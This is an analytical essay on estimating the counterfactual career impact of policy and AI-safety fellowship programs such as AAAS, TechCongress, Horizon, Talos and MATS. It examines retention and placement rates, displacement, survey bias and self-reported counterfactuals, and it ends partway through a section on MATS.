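# Estimating the counterfactual impact of policy talent placement programs

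## Placement programs and the effect to be measured

A policy talent placement program is an organization that selects people with useful expertise, trains or pays them, and puts them into policy jobs for a fixed term. Most programs call these people fellows. A fellow works at a host, such as a legislator's office, a government agency or a think tank. Programs usually hope fellows will stay in policy after the term ends.

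The model dates from 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, sent seven fellows to congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*. Its 2025–26 class had 148 fellows, of whom 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Newer programs do something similar for technology and AI. TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists in the US Congress since 2015, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the Horizon Fellowship, which sends specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies to federal agencies, Congress and Washington think tanks. In Europe, Talos Network trains people for AI policy work and places many of them,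 mostly at think tanks.

The counterfactual impact of a placement program is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Evaluators can't observe the second outcome, so they have to estimate it. Their estimate depends a good deal on administrative details, such as whom the program selects and whose budget covers their salaries.

### From application to the next job

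The programs select fellows in stages. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes an eight-to-ten-week process in which staff read applications with names removed, hold a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and check references before making an offer. Horizon uses written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to the call for its 2027 cohort (reposted by Binghamton University as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*). Talos Network sets a 90-minute test task and an automated interview before anyone on its staff talks to the applicant. At AAAS, panels of former fellows do the first review and selection committees conduct the interviews. Its contract with one large host, the National Institutes of Health (NIH's *Statement of Work*), guarantees NIH a member on some of those committees, so a host can have a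 say in selection well before it meets a fellow.

Selectors look for people who are likely to stay in policy. TechCongress considers applicants' potential for leadership in technology policy and how they plan to use the fellowship in their careers. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that a program that wants people to move into public service has to select those willing to live on public-sector salaries in the long run. He kept the fellowship's pay below what would attract people who would leave afterwards. This approach makes sense for the program, but it makes the program's effect harder to measure because people with those traits are also the most likely to find a policy job on their own.

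The programs then train their fellows briefly. Horizon's 2027 fellows will train remotely and part time from January to March while keeping their existing jobs, and then meet for a weekend in Washington. TechCongress spends three full weeks on legislative procedure, memo writing and visits to people who work on technology policy. Talos runs an eight-week online course and a week in Brussels.

Then the fellow has to find a host. TechCongress sets aside three weeks for this and arranges meetings with offices, but the fellow does most of the choosing. For executive-branch placements, AAAS holds a week of interviews, after which candidates and offices rank one another and AAAS matches the lists. Andrea Henle, later a fellow at the National Science Foundation, wrote on the AAAS blog that she began her week in 2024 with two interviews and raised that to eleven by writing to offices herself. At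 Talos, people on the placement track who do not find a post move to a training-only track. Talos calls them fellows too, so counts of how its fellows fared may include people who never held a placement.

The programs differ most in who pays. Horizon pays its fellows base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and $190,000 or more for a new senior tier. TechCongress pays early-career fellows $6,500 a month, according to its *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Talos asks donors for €20,000 to support a six-month junior placement. In all these cases the host gets a full-time worker and provides only a desk and some supervision. Under AAAS the arrangement depends on the branch of government. Scientific societies pay many of the fellows in Congress, and the American Physical Society offers its 2026–27 fellow a stipend of $88,992, according to the University of Illinois'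 *Now Open*. In the executive branch the host office has to arrange the money before the fellow arrives, according to the checklist in AAAS's *Expectations of Host Office Mentors* (2026). NIH hires its fellows as temporary federal employees, pays them through the federal payroll, and sends AAAS a management fee for each one. An office that receives a fellow free may have had no vacancy at all, whereas one that spends its own money on a fellow could have spent it on somebody else.

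The host supervises the fellow in all of these programs. TechCongress fellows report to a senior staffer, such as a legislative director, and draft bills, prepare hearings and brief members much as other staff do. AAAS asks each host to provide a mentor who meets the fellow for at least half an hour every other week. In AAAS's *Step 7*, applicants accept that their responsibility is to the office where they work. The organizations that pay them are not allowed to expect favors. What a fellow achieves therefore depends on both the program's choice of person and the host's choice of work.

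A Talos placement lasts four to six months, a junior Horizon fellowship six, and a full Horizon or AAAS fellowship twelve, with a possible renewal. Most programs are mainly meant to lead to a job after the term ends. TechCongress gathers each cohort halfway through to discuss the job search and pays for sessions with a career coach. AAAS holds a midyear career conference, and its host mentors write letters of recommendation. Fellows then enter the ordinary job market with policy experience and contacts from the placement, and compete for jobs that other people may also want.

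### One fellow with and without the program

Suppose a machine-learning engineer named Ruth wins a fellowship and spends a year on the staff of a Senate committee. Three years after the fellowship ends, she is working on AI standards at a federal agency. The program would list her among its successes. But before she had heard of the fellowship, she was already writing comments on draft AI rules in her evenings and had applied for two committee jobs.

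The counterfactual is what would have happened without the program, both to Ruth and to the jobs she held. Her third application might have succeeded, or she might have given up and stayed at her company. Evaluators can only guess the answer for one person, so they do better to consider the probabilities of different outcomes across the whole cohort.

Suppose a cohort has 100 fellows, all similar to Ruth, and 80 of them work in policy three years after the program. Among 100 other engineers with the same degrees, 10 do, so the gap is 70 people. If 50 of the fellows would have been in policy by then anyway, because they wanted it and were good enough to get it, then 40 of the 70 are selection bias, the part of the gap that would have appeared without the program. The program changed the careers of 30 people. It raised the average fellow's chance of working in policy that year by 0.3, and this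 change in the chance is the career effect. The share of fellows still in policy cannot be used to measure this effect, because it could be 80 percent whether the program changed nobody's career or the careers of all 80.

Without Ruth, the committee might have hired a lawyer who had read a good deal about AI. If so, Ruth displaced him, because she holds the job he would have held. The displacement rate is the probability that somebody else would have filled the fellow's job.

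Writers on the ethics of careers have long discussed this problem as replaceability. A common example, which the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, attributes to the careers adviser Benjamin Todd, is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Most of those patients would have lived without her, because another surgeon would have had the post. But replacement need not be complete. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that one more worker in a field raises the expected number of people employed there by between zero and one. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours backed away from its early emphasis on the idea and advised job seekers to ask employers what they would do if they could not hire them.

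So an estimate has to answer whether the person would have got there without the program, and whether the job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. These questions are separate, because Ruth may owe her career entirely to the fellowship and still hold a job that the lawyer would have done just as well. A reader commenting on a fundraising appeal by Talos Network raised the second question as their biggest one, asking whether Talos fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than the people the hosts would have hired instead.

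### The formula

When Ruth spends a year in policy that she would not have spent there without the program, a convenient unit for measuring the effect is a year's work by the person who would otherwise hold her job.

With the program, Ruth does the job and contributes v_F. With probability d, someone else would have had the job without the program and now works elsewhere, contributing a_R. The expected total is v_F + d × a_R.

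Without the program, Ruth does something else and contributes o_F. The value of o_F need not be zero, since an engineer can affect policy from outside government or do other work that the evaluator cares about. The other person holds the job with probability d and contributes v_R. Otherwise the job stays empty or never exists, and there is no contribution from it. The expected total is o_F + d × v_R.

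Subtract the second total from the first and the result is v_F − o_F − d(v_R − a_R). This is the value of having Ruth in policy for a year instead of out of it. The program only deserves that value to the extent that it changed the chance of her being there, so each year's figure has to be multiplied by that year's career effect, c_t, and the years added up:

effect of one fellow = sum over years t of c_t × [v_F − o_F − d(v_R − a_R)]

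The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Ruth is 30 percent better than the lawyer, so v_F is 1.3 and v_R is 1.0. Suppose also that her outside work is worth 0.2, the chance that the committee would have filled the job is 0.5, and the lawyer contributes 0.4 wherever he goes instead.

| Expected contribution in one year | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| The lawyer | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 |
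| Total | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The difference is 0.8 per year. With a career effect of 0.3, an average fellow in Ruth's cohort adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 that year. A reader of Ruth's biography might have credited the program with 1.3.

Displacement changes the result less than one might expect here. If the committee would certainly have left the job empty, the effect rises from 0.8 to 1.1. If it would certainly have hired the lawyer, the effect falls to 0.5, which is still positive because Ruth is better at the job and the lawyer does other valuable work instead. Ruth's own alternative can matter more. If she would otherwise have done technical safety research worth 1.0 to the evaluator, the effect is 1.3 − 1.0 − 0.3 = 0, and the program has moved an able person from one useful place to another. If her alternative were slightly better than that, the effect would be negative.

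Estimating a_R is complicated because the lawyer's next job may also have had another taker, who then goes elsewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the iteration effect and replaced his initial comparison between a person and their replacement with an analysis of each step in the chain. *Replaceability with differing priorities* is the closest precedent for the formula above; it has a separate term for a post that would have stayed empty and further terms for each later displacement. Treating a_R as a net figure for the whole chain is simpler. If the lawyer contributes 0.7 in his new post, but has a 0.5 chance of pushing out someone who would have contributed 0.6 there and now contributes nothing, his net value is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. Nobody is likely to follow the chain beyond a step or two, and a_R will be the least certain number in most estimates.

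Two other simplifications may distort the estimate. First, the values should describe the people whose careers the program changed, who may differ from the average fellow. If the most able fellows would have entered policy anyway, an average v_F for the whole cohort is too high. Second, a fellow who would have been in policy anyway has a career effect of zero, so the formula counts no benefit from her fellowship, even if it made her better at the work or got her into a more important office. An evaluator who thinks this happens should add that benefit separately. For example, if half the cohort would have been in policy anyway and the fellowship makes them 0.2 more valuable there, the added benefit is 0.1 per fellow per year.

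### Lasting changes and faster starts

Talos advertises its fellowship as "launching and accelerating" European policy careers. These are different effects, but they can look identical in a survey of former fellows.

Suppose the fellows of two programs all have a 0.8 chance of working in policy in every year after the fellowship. Without the first program, its fellows' chance would have stayed at 0.5, so its career effect is 0.3 every year. Without the second, the chance would have been 0.2 in the first year, 0.4 in the second, 0.6 in the third, and 0.8 from the fourth year on, so its career effect is 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.2, and zero after that. Speeding up a career is the case in which the career effect is positive early and then disappears.

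A survey in year five would find 80 percent of both programs' fellows working in policy. Over ten years, though, the program with the lasting effect adds 3.0 years of policy work per fellow, while the one that gets people into policy sooner adds 1.2. At 0.8 per year, the totals are 2.4 and 0.96. Over the first three years, the program that gets people in sooner adds more, 1.2 years per fellow compared with 0.9.

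Career effects can also be negative. Khan writes that TechCongress wants to change the arc of people's careers and also to let them find out whether policy suits them. Some will find that it does not. If one of them would otherwise have spent years unhappily in a policy job, the program has reduced that person's time in policy, and this may well be better for everyone.

### Who is asking, and over what period

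A fellow, a host and a funder can put the same question and need different answers.

If Ruth declines her place, the program may well offer it to the next applicant. Her own counterfactual would then be a world with another fellow, probably a good one, in some office, rather than a world without the program. She also has her salary and happiness to think about. In his paper on replaceability, MacAskill (2014) grants that such prudential concerns can be strong reasons for action, but he ranks careers only by altruistic reasons.

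The committee cares only about the work done in its office, not about what Ruth would have done at her company or where the lawyer ends up. Its measure of the effect is therefore v_F − d × v_R, or 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. This equals the full effect only because the two quantities it leaves out, Ruth's outside work and the lawyer's expected contribution elsewhere, are both 0.2 in the example and cancel. If Ruth's alternative were the research job worth 1.0, the committee's figure would still be 0.8, but the full effect would be zero.

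A funder needs the whole formula and has to decide what counts as value in it. A donor who wants to reduce risks from advanced AI may place a high value on a fellow who drafts rules for frontier models and almost none on one who works on broadband, even if both hosts are very happy with their fellows. The donor cannot steer the work. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows and hosts set their own agendas and that Horizon turns down money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. A funder considering paying for five more places also needs to know the effect of the last five fellows, which may be quite different from the effect of the whole program.

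The effect to be measured depends on the time period as much as on who is asking. TechCongress warns that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their term, and it judges them more by what they learn, so a one-year evaluation would miss most of what the program is trying to do. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, was written early and judged that nobody could yet confidently assess the program's effect on fellows' careers. Waiting for later results also has a drawback, since important decisions may be made in the meantime. Someone who expects the main decisions about AI to fall within three years should count only those years, and on the numbers above would prefer the program that only gets people into policy jobs sooner. Someone with a thirty-year view of government capacity would choose the other program.

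## What placement and retention rates show

Programs usually publish a placement rate, which is the share of fellows who found a host, and a retention rate, which is the share of former fellows who work in policy at a stated time after the program. Neither measures the career effect, but a reader who knows whom the program counted can use the retention rate as an upper limit on it.

The placement rate is less informative than the retention rate when the program pays the salaries. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a summer 2025 call for applicants, gives a placement rate of 100 percent. In the following year's call, which Binghamton University reposted, Horizon gives a matching rate of "nearly 100%" and adds that most fellows receive several offers. Offices get these experts for free, so the rates mostly show that Horizon chooses people whom offices like and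 introduces them well. The change from 100 to nearly 100 percent could come from a single unmatched person, since the 2026 cohort had 35 places.

### How to read 58 out of 83

Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70 percent, moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". This is the easiest published retention figure to check because Talos gives both the numerator and the denominator.

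The numerator may include people who "transitioned" into a role but have since left it. Someone who spent eight months at a Brussels think tank and then joined a bank could still be one of the 58. A strict retention rate would count only people who hold such a role on a given date, and it could be much lower.

The denominator is also uncertain. In the same fundraising appeal, Talos describes an alumni network of over 100 people. Those not among the 83 may be recent fellows who have not had time to find a job, and if so, leaving them out is reasonable. If the network has exactly 100 members, all of them alumni, the rate for the whole group is between 58 percent, if none of the other 17 found a relevant role, and 75 percent, if all of them did. Some of the 83 may have taken only the training, and the rate for those who held a placement might well be higher.

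Placement rates also depend on how long alumni have had to find a relevant role. A fellow from 2022 had about three years, while one from late 2025 had a few months at most. A pooled rate averages over these differences, so it can fall when a program grows quickly and has many recent alumni, even if every cohort does as well as the one before.

The definition of success matters at least as much. Talos says "AI policy and safety" in one place and "AI safety" in another, and its examples include the European Commission, think tanks and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which also employs technical researchers. The 70 percent figure therefore doesn't show how many alumni work for governments. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad set a goal of moving more than 200 people into AI policy careers by 2030, out of more than 400 graduates. That is about half, well below the 70 percent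 that Talos now reports. The goal may have been cautious, or "AI policy careers" may be the narrower category.

The last thing to check is the response rate, which Talos doesn't report. Its staff may know where all 83 alumni work. When a program relies on a survey, readers can use the response rate to calculate a range for the true share of alumni working in policy. If a share r of alumni reply and a share p of respondents work in policy, the true share is between r × p, if no nonrespondents work in policy, and r × p + (1 − r), if all of them do. With a 60 percent response rate and 80 percent of respondents in policy, the true share could be between 48 and 88 percent.

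Chance adds some uncertainty even when every alum replies. If the 83 alumni are a sample of the people Talos might have trained, a conventional 95 percent interval around the 70 percent runs from about 59 to 79 percent. A drop to 65 percent next year could therefore be due to chance.

### The same alumni under different definitions

Horizon's retention rate depends on what counts as retention. In the 2026 call, Horizon wrote that 100 percent of alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service positions or to graduate programs, and that more than 90 percent had moved into full-time roles in policy and government. These figures can both be true of the same people because the first also counts graduate students. Horizon names the Pardee RAND Graduate School as one of the schools, and counting a student there as retained seems fair because it teaches policy analysis. A fellow who left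 to do a doctorate in machine learning would be harder to classify.

The figure has also changed over time. Founders Pledge, writing when Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows, reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy and public service roles, and did not mention graduate study. Horizon's 2027 call keeps "over 90%" but drops the 100 percent claim. In a 2026 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service says only that "a large majority" stay. These statements may all describe much the same record. Horizon gives no exact number of alumni, only "dozens" in the 2026 call. If there were 50, "over 90%" would mean that at most four had done something else, and each person would account for two percentage points.

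TechCongress's numbers differ far more, because it has published a narrow count as well as broad ones. *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and that 35 of them (27 percent) had become full-time congressional staff. An earlier TechCongress page, *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, gave 30 of 123, or 24 percent. On a job board, TechCongress writes that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, and in a post on a 2025 conference it puts two-thirds of its alumni in "the public sector and social impact spaces". Two-thirds of 130 is about 87 people, so some 50 alumni count as successes under the broad definitions but not under the narrow one. Presumably many of them work for federal agencies. Adding "social impact" to the public sector should raise the share, yet the two shares are almost the same, so at least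 one of them is probably a rough figure.

The same question applies to TechCongress's 35 as to Talos's 58. TechCongress added five new staffers to 30 earlier ones, so if any of the 30 have left Congress, fewer than 35 work there now. Khan writes that 15 new fellows started in January 2026 and that the total is now nearly 140. Dividing 35 by 140 gives 25 percent, but the 140 includes those 15, who were still fellows and could not yet have become staffers.

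| Program | What counts as success | Published figure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 2026 call | Policy or public service job, or graduate study | 100% | "dozens" of alumni |
| Horizon, 2026 and 2027 calls | Full-time role in policy or government | Over 90% | no exact number |
| TechCongress | Public sector | Over two-thirds | not given |
| TechCongress | Public sector or social impact | Two-thirds | not given |
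| TechCongress, December 2025 | Full-time congressional staff | 35 (27%) | 130 fellows placed |
| Talos, 2022–2025 | Role contributing to AI policy and safety | 58 (70%) | 83 alumni |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the three programs. On the narrowest definition, TechCongress looks much worse than Talos, but Talos does not report how many of its alumni work for a parliament, and that number may be small.

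### A count from outside

Christopher Clay built a dataset from the public profiles of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, so it doesn't depend on what the programs report. Most of the fellowships train researchers. The largest, MATS, trains AI safety researchers and accounts for 218 of the alumni, while Talos accounts for 62. Clay found that around 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

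That 80 percent is rougher than the rest of his results. Clay produced it quickly during a summer research project. He used AI tools to extract the data and decided who worked in AI safety by his own judgment, without a formal definition. He told readers to treat the figure as directional. His later count of people who did more than one fellowship is based on a manual check of the profiles. Anyone quoting the dataset should distinguish the two figures and not give the 80 percent the later date.

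The dataset includes only people who mention a fellowship on their LinkedIn profile, and Clay estimates that these are a third to a half of all alumni. Counts from MATS and ERA, another research fellowship, roughly agree. MATS has reported 446 alumni, about twice as many as Clay found. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows, compared with the 84 he found. His coverage of Talos looks better, with 62 people compared with Talos's own count of 83, although his profiles include some current participants.

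As the bounds above show, the 80 percent figure alone leaves a wide range for the share of all alumni who work in AI safety. If Clay found half of all alumni, the true share lies between 40 and 90 percent. If he found a third, it lies between 27 and 93 percent. If half of the missing alumni work in AI safety, the overall share is 65 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

The missing people probably do worse than those he found. An engineer who disliked a fellowship and went back to writing payroll software has less reason to keep it on her profile than someone applying for AI safety jobs. A commenter on the dataset pointed out that some senior people may have removed their fellowship to avoid unwanted messages, but thought the first explanation more likely. For policy programs, people in national security jobs also sometimes keep thin public profiles. Their absence biases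 the results in the opposite direction, but I would guess that there are too few of them to cancel the original bias.

Surveys have the same weakness. When MATS surveyed its alumni about their careers in the third quarter of 2025, 123 of the 446 replied. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyzes the replies, describes them as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. Clay noted that MATS's retention estimate is close to his 80 percent. If both counts miss people who left, their agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

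Some of the people Clay found were still in the field because another program was paying them. Of the 647, 72 did a further fellowship, including 12 of the 62 from Talos. A count taken during that later fellowship would include them as retained, although they had not yet found an ordinary job. Both programs can also claim the same person, which matters when a funder divides credit between them. Clay's nine program totals add up to 665, presumably because some people appear in two of them.

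Another reader asked how many alumni work for the companies building the most advanced AI. Clay estimated about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, not counting those on explicit safety teams. Some funders would see these 30 as a loss and others as harm, but they count the same as the payroll engineer in a retention rate.

### Why a high rate can go with a small effect

The career effect is the retention rate, R, minus B, the share of the same fellows who would have been working in policy at the time of measurement without the program. A program can observe R but not B. Since B is between 0 and 1, the effect is between R − 1 and R. If Talos's 70 percent retention rate is accurate, its average effect on its alumni is between −0.3 and 0.7. Most people would put it above zero because they believe B is below 0.7, but the retention rate doesn't establish that.

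Selecting more committed applicants raises R but lowers the program's effect. Suppose committed applicants have a 0.9 chance of working in policy three years later if they take part and a 0.8 chance if they don't, while undecided applicants have a 0.6 chance with the program and a 0.2 chance without it. The table compares two ways to fill 100 places.

| Cohort | In policy with the program | In policy without it | Careers changed |
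|---|---|---|---|
| 80 committed, 20 undecided | 84 | 68 | 16 |
| 20 committed, 80 undecided | 66 | 32 | 34 |

The cohort with the lower retention rate has twice the effect. A funder who rewarded retention would push the program toward cohorts like the first, and staff could select them in good faith by choosing the applicants who seemed most serious. The second cohort isn't necessarily better, since undecided applicants may do less valuable work once they are in policy, but the retention rate doesn't measure the value of their work either.

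An evaluator has to look at people who did not take part to estimate B. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* compares fellows with finalists who did not take part, and finds that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job the year after.

Retention is still useful for spotting failure because R is an upper limit on the program's effect. If only 15 of 100 former fellows work in policy after three years, the program can't have put more than 15 extra people there at that point. Finding this limit doesn't require a comparison group.

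The retention rate also helps in comparing two programs that draw on the same kind of applicant. The gap between their retention rates equals the gap between their effects plus the gap between their baselines, so when the baselines are equal, the gap in retention is the gap in effects. Two programs that place mid-career engineers in the same committees, and often admit each other's rejected applicants, come close to having equal baselines. Horizon and Talos don't, since they recruit for different labor markets.

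The same reasoning applies to one program over time. A fall in retention is a warning if the program still admits the same kind of people, but programs change. Between its 2026 and 2027 calls, Horizon raised base pay for its standard fellows from $113,000 to $130,000 and added the senior tier. TechCongress has admitted journalists, geneticists and economists as its idea of a technologist widened, and in 2026 it tried out new categories for climate, space, criminal justice and digital services, according to Khan. Each change may bring in people with a different B. Cohorts are also small, so in a group of 35, a drop from 90 to 80 percent is three or four people.

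### Layoffs, expired funding and lost elections

Retention also depends on whether there are jobs to stay in. President Trump froze federal hiring in January 2025, and mass layoffs followed. The Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review* (2026) describes the layoffs as part of a year of unprecedented threats to the civil service. *Some former federal employees are still struggling to find the right fit* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that some people who lost their jobs were still struggling in October 2026 to find work that matched their skills. A fellow whose term ended in 2025 was therefore looking for work alongside experienced former officials.

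By late 2026 the government was recruiting again. Newhouse (2026) reports in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, visited a Texas university with the transportation secretary to urge students to consider federal careers. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has hosted Horizon fellows, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September. The agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, so policy specialists may not have benefited much. Clearance delays also affect measured placement rates, because a survey would count a former fellow who has a job offer but no clearance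 as out of policy, even if they started the job a few months later.

A bad job market lowers retention, but it also lowers the baseline. If retention falls from 80 to 60 percent while the baseline falls from 50 to 30 percent, the program's effect is still 30 percentage points. The effect could also grow, if a fellow's contacts matter more when jobs are scarce, or shrink, if the agencies that used to hire fellows stop hiring. An evaluator who sees only the fall in retention can't tell which of these happened, and shouldn't blame the program for the fall.

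Retention drops when fellows' funding ends, in good years and bad, because a host that wants to keep a fellow then needs a vacancy and a budget of its own, and it may have neither. A Horizon fellow who renews can spend two years in policy before anyone learns whether an employer will pay for them. A retention rate that includes fellows still in a funded term will therefore be too high, while one measured a month after the term ends may be too low because some fellows will still be job hunting. Measuring twelve months after the last payment is fairer than either.

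Retention among congressional staff depends partly on elections. Personal staff usually lose their jobs when their member retires or is defeated, and a change of party control reshuffles committee staffs. Of the five 2025 fellows whom TechCongress announced as new staffers, three joined a member's personal office and two joined committees. A survey taken just before an election could give a quite different retention rate for the same people than one taken a few months after it.

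### Programs that require service

Some public programs require participants to stay for a set period. The National Health Service Corps pays for clinicians' training, or repays their student loans, in return for at least two years' work in places that are short of health care. The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service funds cybersecurity students in return for a period of government work after they graduate. Recipients who don't complete this service must repay the scholarship (NSF 2023), and whatever they fail to repay becomes a federal loan.

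Retention is more informative after the service obligation ends, because during the service period many recipients stay mainly to avoid owing money. Suppose that 95 percent of recipients work for the government in the last month of their service and 65 percent do six months later. Many of those who left had probably stayed until then to avoid the debt. The 65 percent who remained want the job, though many of them may have wanted it before they applied. CyberCorps placed well over 90 percent of its graduates in its early years, but it had selected them partly for their wish to work for the federal government.

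CyberCorps has trouble measuring retention. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the program fully met 13 of 19 legal requirements and partially met the other six. The law requires recipients to send OPM verifiable proof of employment every year, but officials acknowledged that they get it only at the start and end of the service period. NSF must also report how long recipients stay in their jobs, which OPM tries to measure by surveying them. So even a program whose recipients are legally required to report their employment depends on survey responses, and a nonprofit fellowship has less power to make people reply.

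Placement rates also depend on who is counted in the denominator. NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2023) lists placement rates by year of enrollment in one appendix and students released from their obligations in another. The program's early agreements released graduates for whom no federal position became available. Leaving them out of the denominator would raise the placement rate, especially in the years when agencies hired least.

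Congress has also debated what should count as service. *Senate Report 115-263* describes a bill that would let recipients work for critical infrastructure nonprofits affiliated with state, local or tribal governments, while giving priority to placing at least 80 percent in federal agencies. A recipient at a nonprofit that runs a town's water system would then count as a success, but the program would miss its target if more than 20 percent of recipients worked outside federal agencies. NSF and OPM have since studied a similar scholarship for AI specialists, according to NSF's *SFS biennial reports* page. That program would also have to define what counts as service.

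An obligation also changes who applies. People unsure about government work will hesitate to sign up for a possible debt, so a program with an obligation will tend to recruit people with a high B. AI policy fellowships generally rely on fellows' interest in the work rather than on debt, so they may reach more undecided people but have a lower retention rate.

### When leaving is a success

Some programs want people to move between government, industry and research, so an alum who leaves government hasn't necessarily failed. ERA describes its alumni as working in influential roles across industry, academia and governments. An engineer who returns to an AI company after a year on a Senate committee may explain to her coworkers what a proposed rule is for, or tell a former colleague on the committee why it won't work. The formula in the previous section leaves out this benefit because it counts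 only extra time in policy. An evaluator would have to add the change in the value of her outside work separately.

This view can excuse any outcome. If government, company and university jobs all count as success, hardly any alum can fail, and a 100 percent rate is uninformative. A program can avoid this by stating before the fellowship starts which later jobs it will count. TechCongress has made that choice by calling itself a pipeline for technical expertise into the public sector. By that definition, a fellow who returns to a software company does not count as a success, even if the fellowship let her find out whether policy suits her, which Khan gives as one of its aims.

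A job history measures retention better than a survey at a single date for alumni who move in and out of policy work. Suppose Ruth works at her agency for three years after the fellowship, spends the next three at a company, and then returns to government to run an office. A survey in year five would count her as lost, and one in year eight would count her as retained. She did policy work for five of the eight years, which is the kind of figure the formula needs. A program can collect these histories by asking each alum once a year for their employer and job title.

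## Asking fellows what they would have done otherwise

A program that knows its retention rate still needs to estimate B, the share of the same fellows who would have been working in policy anyway. The easiest way is to ask the fellows, and evaluators call the answer a self-reported counterfactual. The method is common because a program only has to add a question to a survey it already sends.

### From answers to a number

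Suppose Ruth's program writes to her three years after the fellowship and asks whether she would be working in policy today if she had not taken part. She can answer yes, probably, possibly or no. An evaluator turns these answers into probabilities, perhaps 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and averages them over all the fellows to estimate B.

Ruth has to guess too. Unlike any evaluator, she knows how close she was to giving up after two failed applications, but she doesn't know whether a third would have succeeded.

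The evaluator also needs answers from fellows who have left policy. In Ruth's cohort, 80 of 100 fellows work in policy after three years. Suppose 45 of those 80 would be working in policy without the fellowship, and so would 5 of the 20 who left, perhaps because the fellowship put them off. Then B is 50 percent, and the program added a net 30 people. An evaluator who surveys only the 80 will credit the program with adding 35. The 20 who left are probably the least likely to reply.

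Few programs publish enough for others to check such a calculation. In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS, Talos and Horizon, had made public about their results. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Every program that mentioned a counterfactual had estimated it by asking participants. The auditor attributed much of this to small staffs with no training in evaluation. Some evaluations also remain unpublished. After the audit, ML4Good, a training program outside the 17, released its own assessment, with a response rate and a cost per outcome but no comparison group.

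### What MATS's 78 percent means

MATS trains researchers rather than policy staff, but it has some of the best-documented alumni surveys in AI safety. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Asked about their publications, 78 percent said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

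That figure combines two different answers. Suppose "possibly" means a 30 percent chance that the publication depended on MATS and "probably" means a 70 percent chance.

| How the 78 percent divides | Expected share of publications that depended on MATS |
|---|---|
| All "possibly" | 23% |
| Half and half | 39% |
| All "probably" | 55% |
| Every answer counted as a definite yes | 78% |

The evaluator also has to choose the 30 and 70 percent. Some people say "possibly" when they mean one chance in twenty.

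The 78 percent comes to just 38 or so people. Only 68 percent of respondents, about 49 people, had published alignment research, so the 78 percent must refer to them. MATS had roughly 157 alumni from those programs, and 85 of them did not reply.

Publications are also easy to credit to a program. Fellows who spend a summer on a project with a mentor they met through MATS can truthfully say that the paper would not exist without the program, even if they would have written a different one elsewhere. Ruth would say the same of the bill she drafted for her committee. Neither answer helps much in estimating whether the person would have entered the field anyway.

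MATS's questions about jobs come closer to measuring what alumni would have done otherwise, but they cover whether the program contributed. Among alumni who had got past a first round of interviews, 8 percent said MATS had not contributed to their progress. The rest said it had helped in some way, for instance by improving their skills or résumés. A good reference can contribute to an application that would have succeeded without it, so the other 92 percent can't all count as careers that MATS changed.

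Thirty percent of respondents said they would have joined MATS without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The auditor took this as a sign that MATS may be measuring whom it selects rather than its effect on them, since people willing to work unpaid are the most likely to have found their own way into the field. That may be so, but people who think they have no other way in would also be willing to work unpaid. These answers are better evidence about the stipend than about the program, because MATS could probably have kept these fellows without paying them.

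MATS also asked whether it had made any outcome worse, a useful question for other programs to copy. Most of the published answers describe minor downsides, such as time away from a doctorate. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another said the experience had slowed their involvement in AI safety.

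In MATS's 2025 survey, alumni also described how the program had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* treats these accounts as subjective and as evidence about the upper end of the program's impact.

### What speeding people up is worth

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to the audit that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, and he argued that they would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option.

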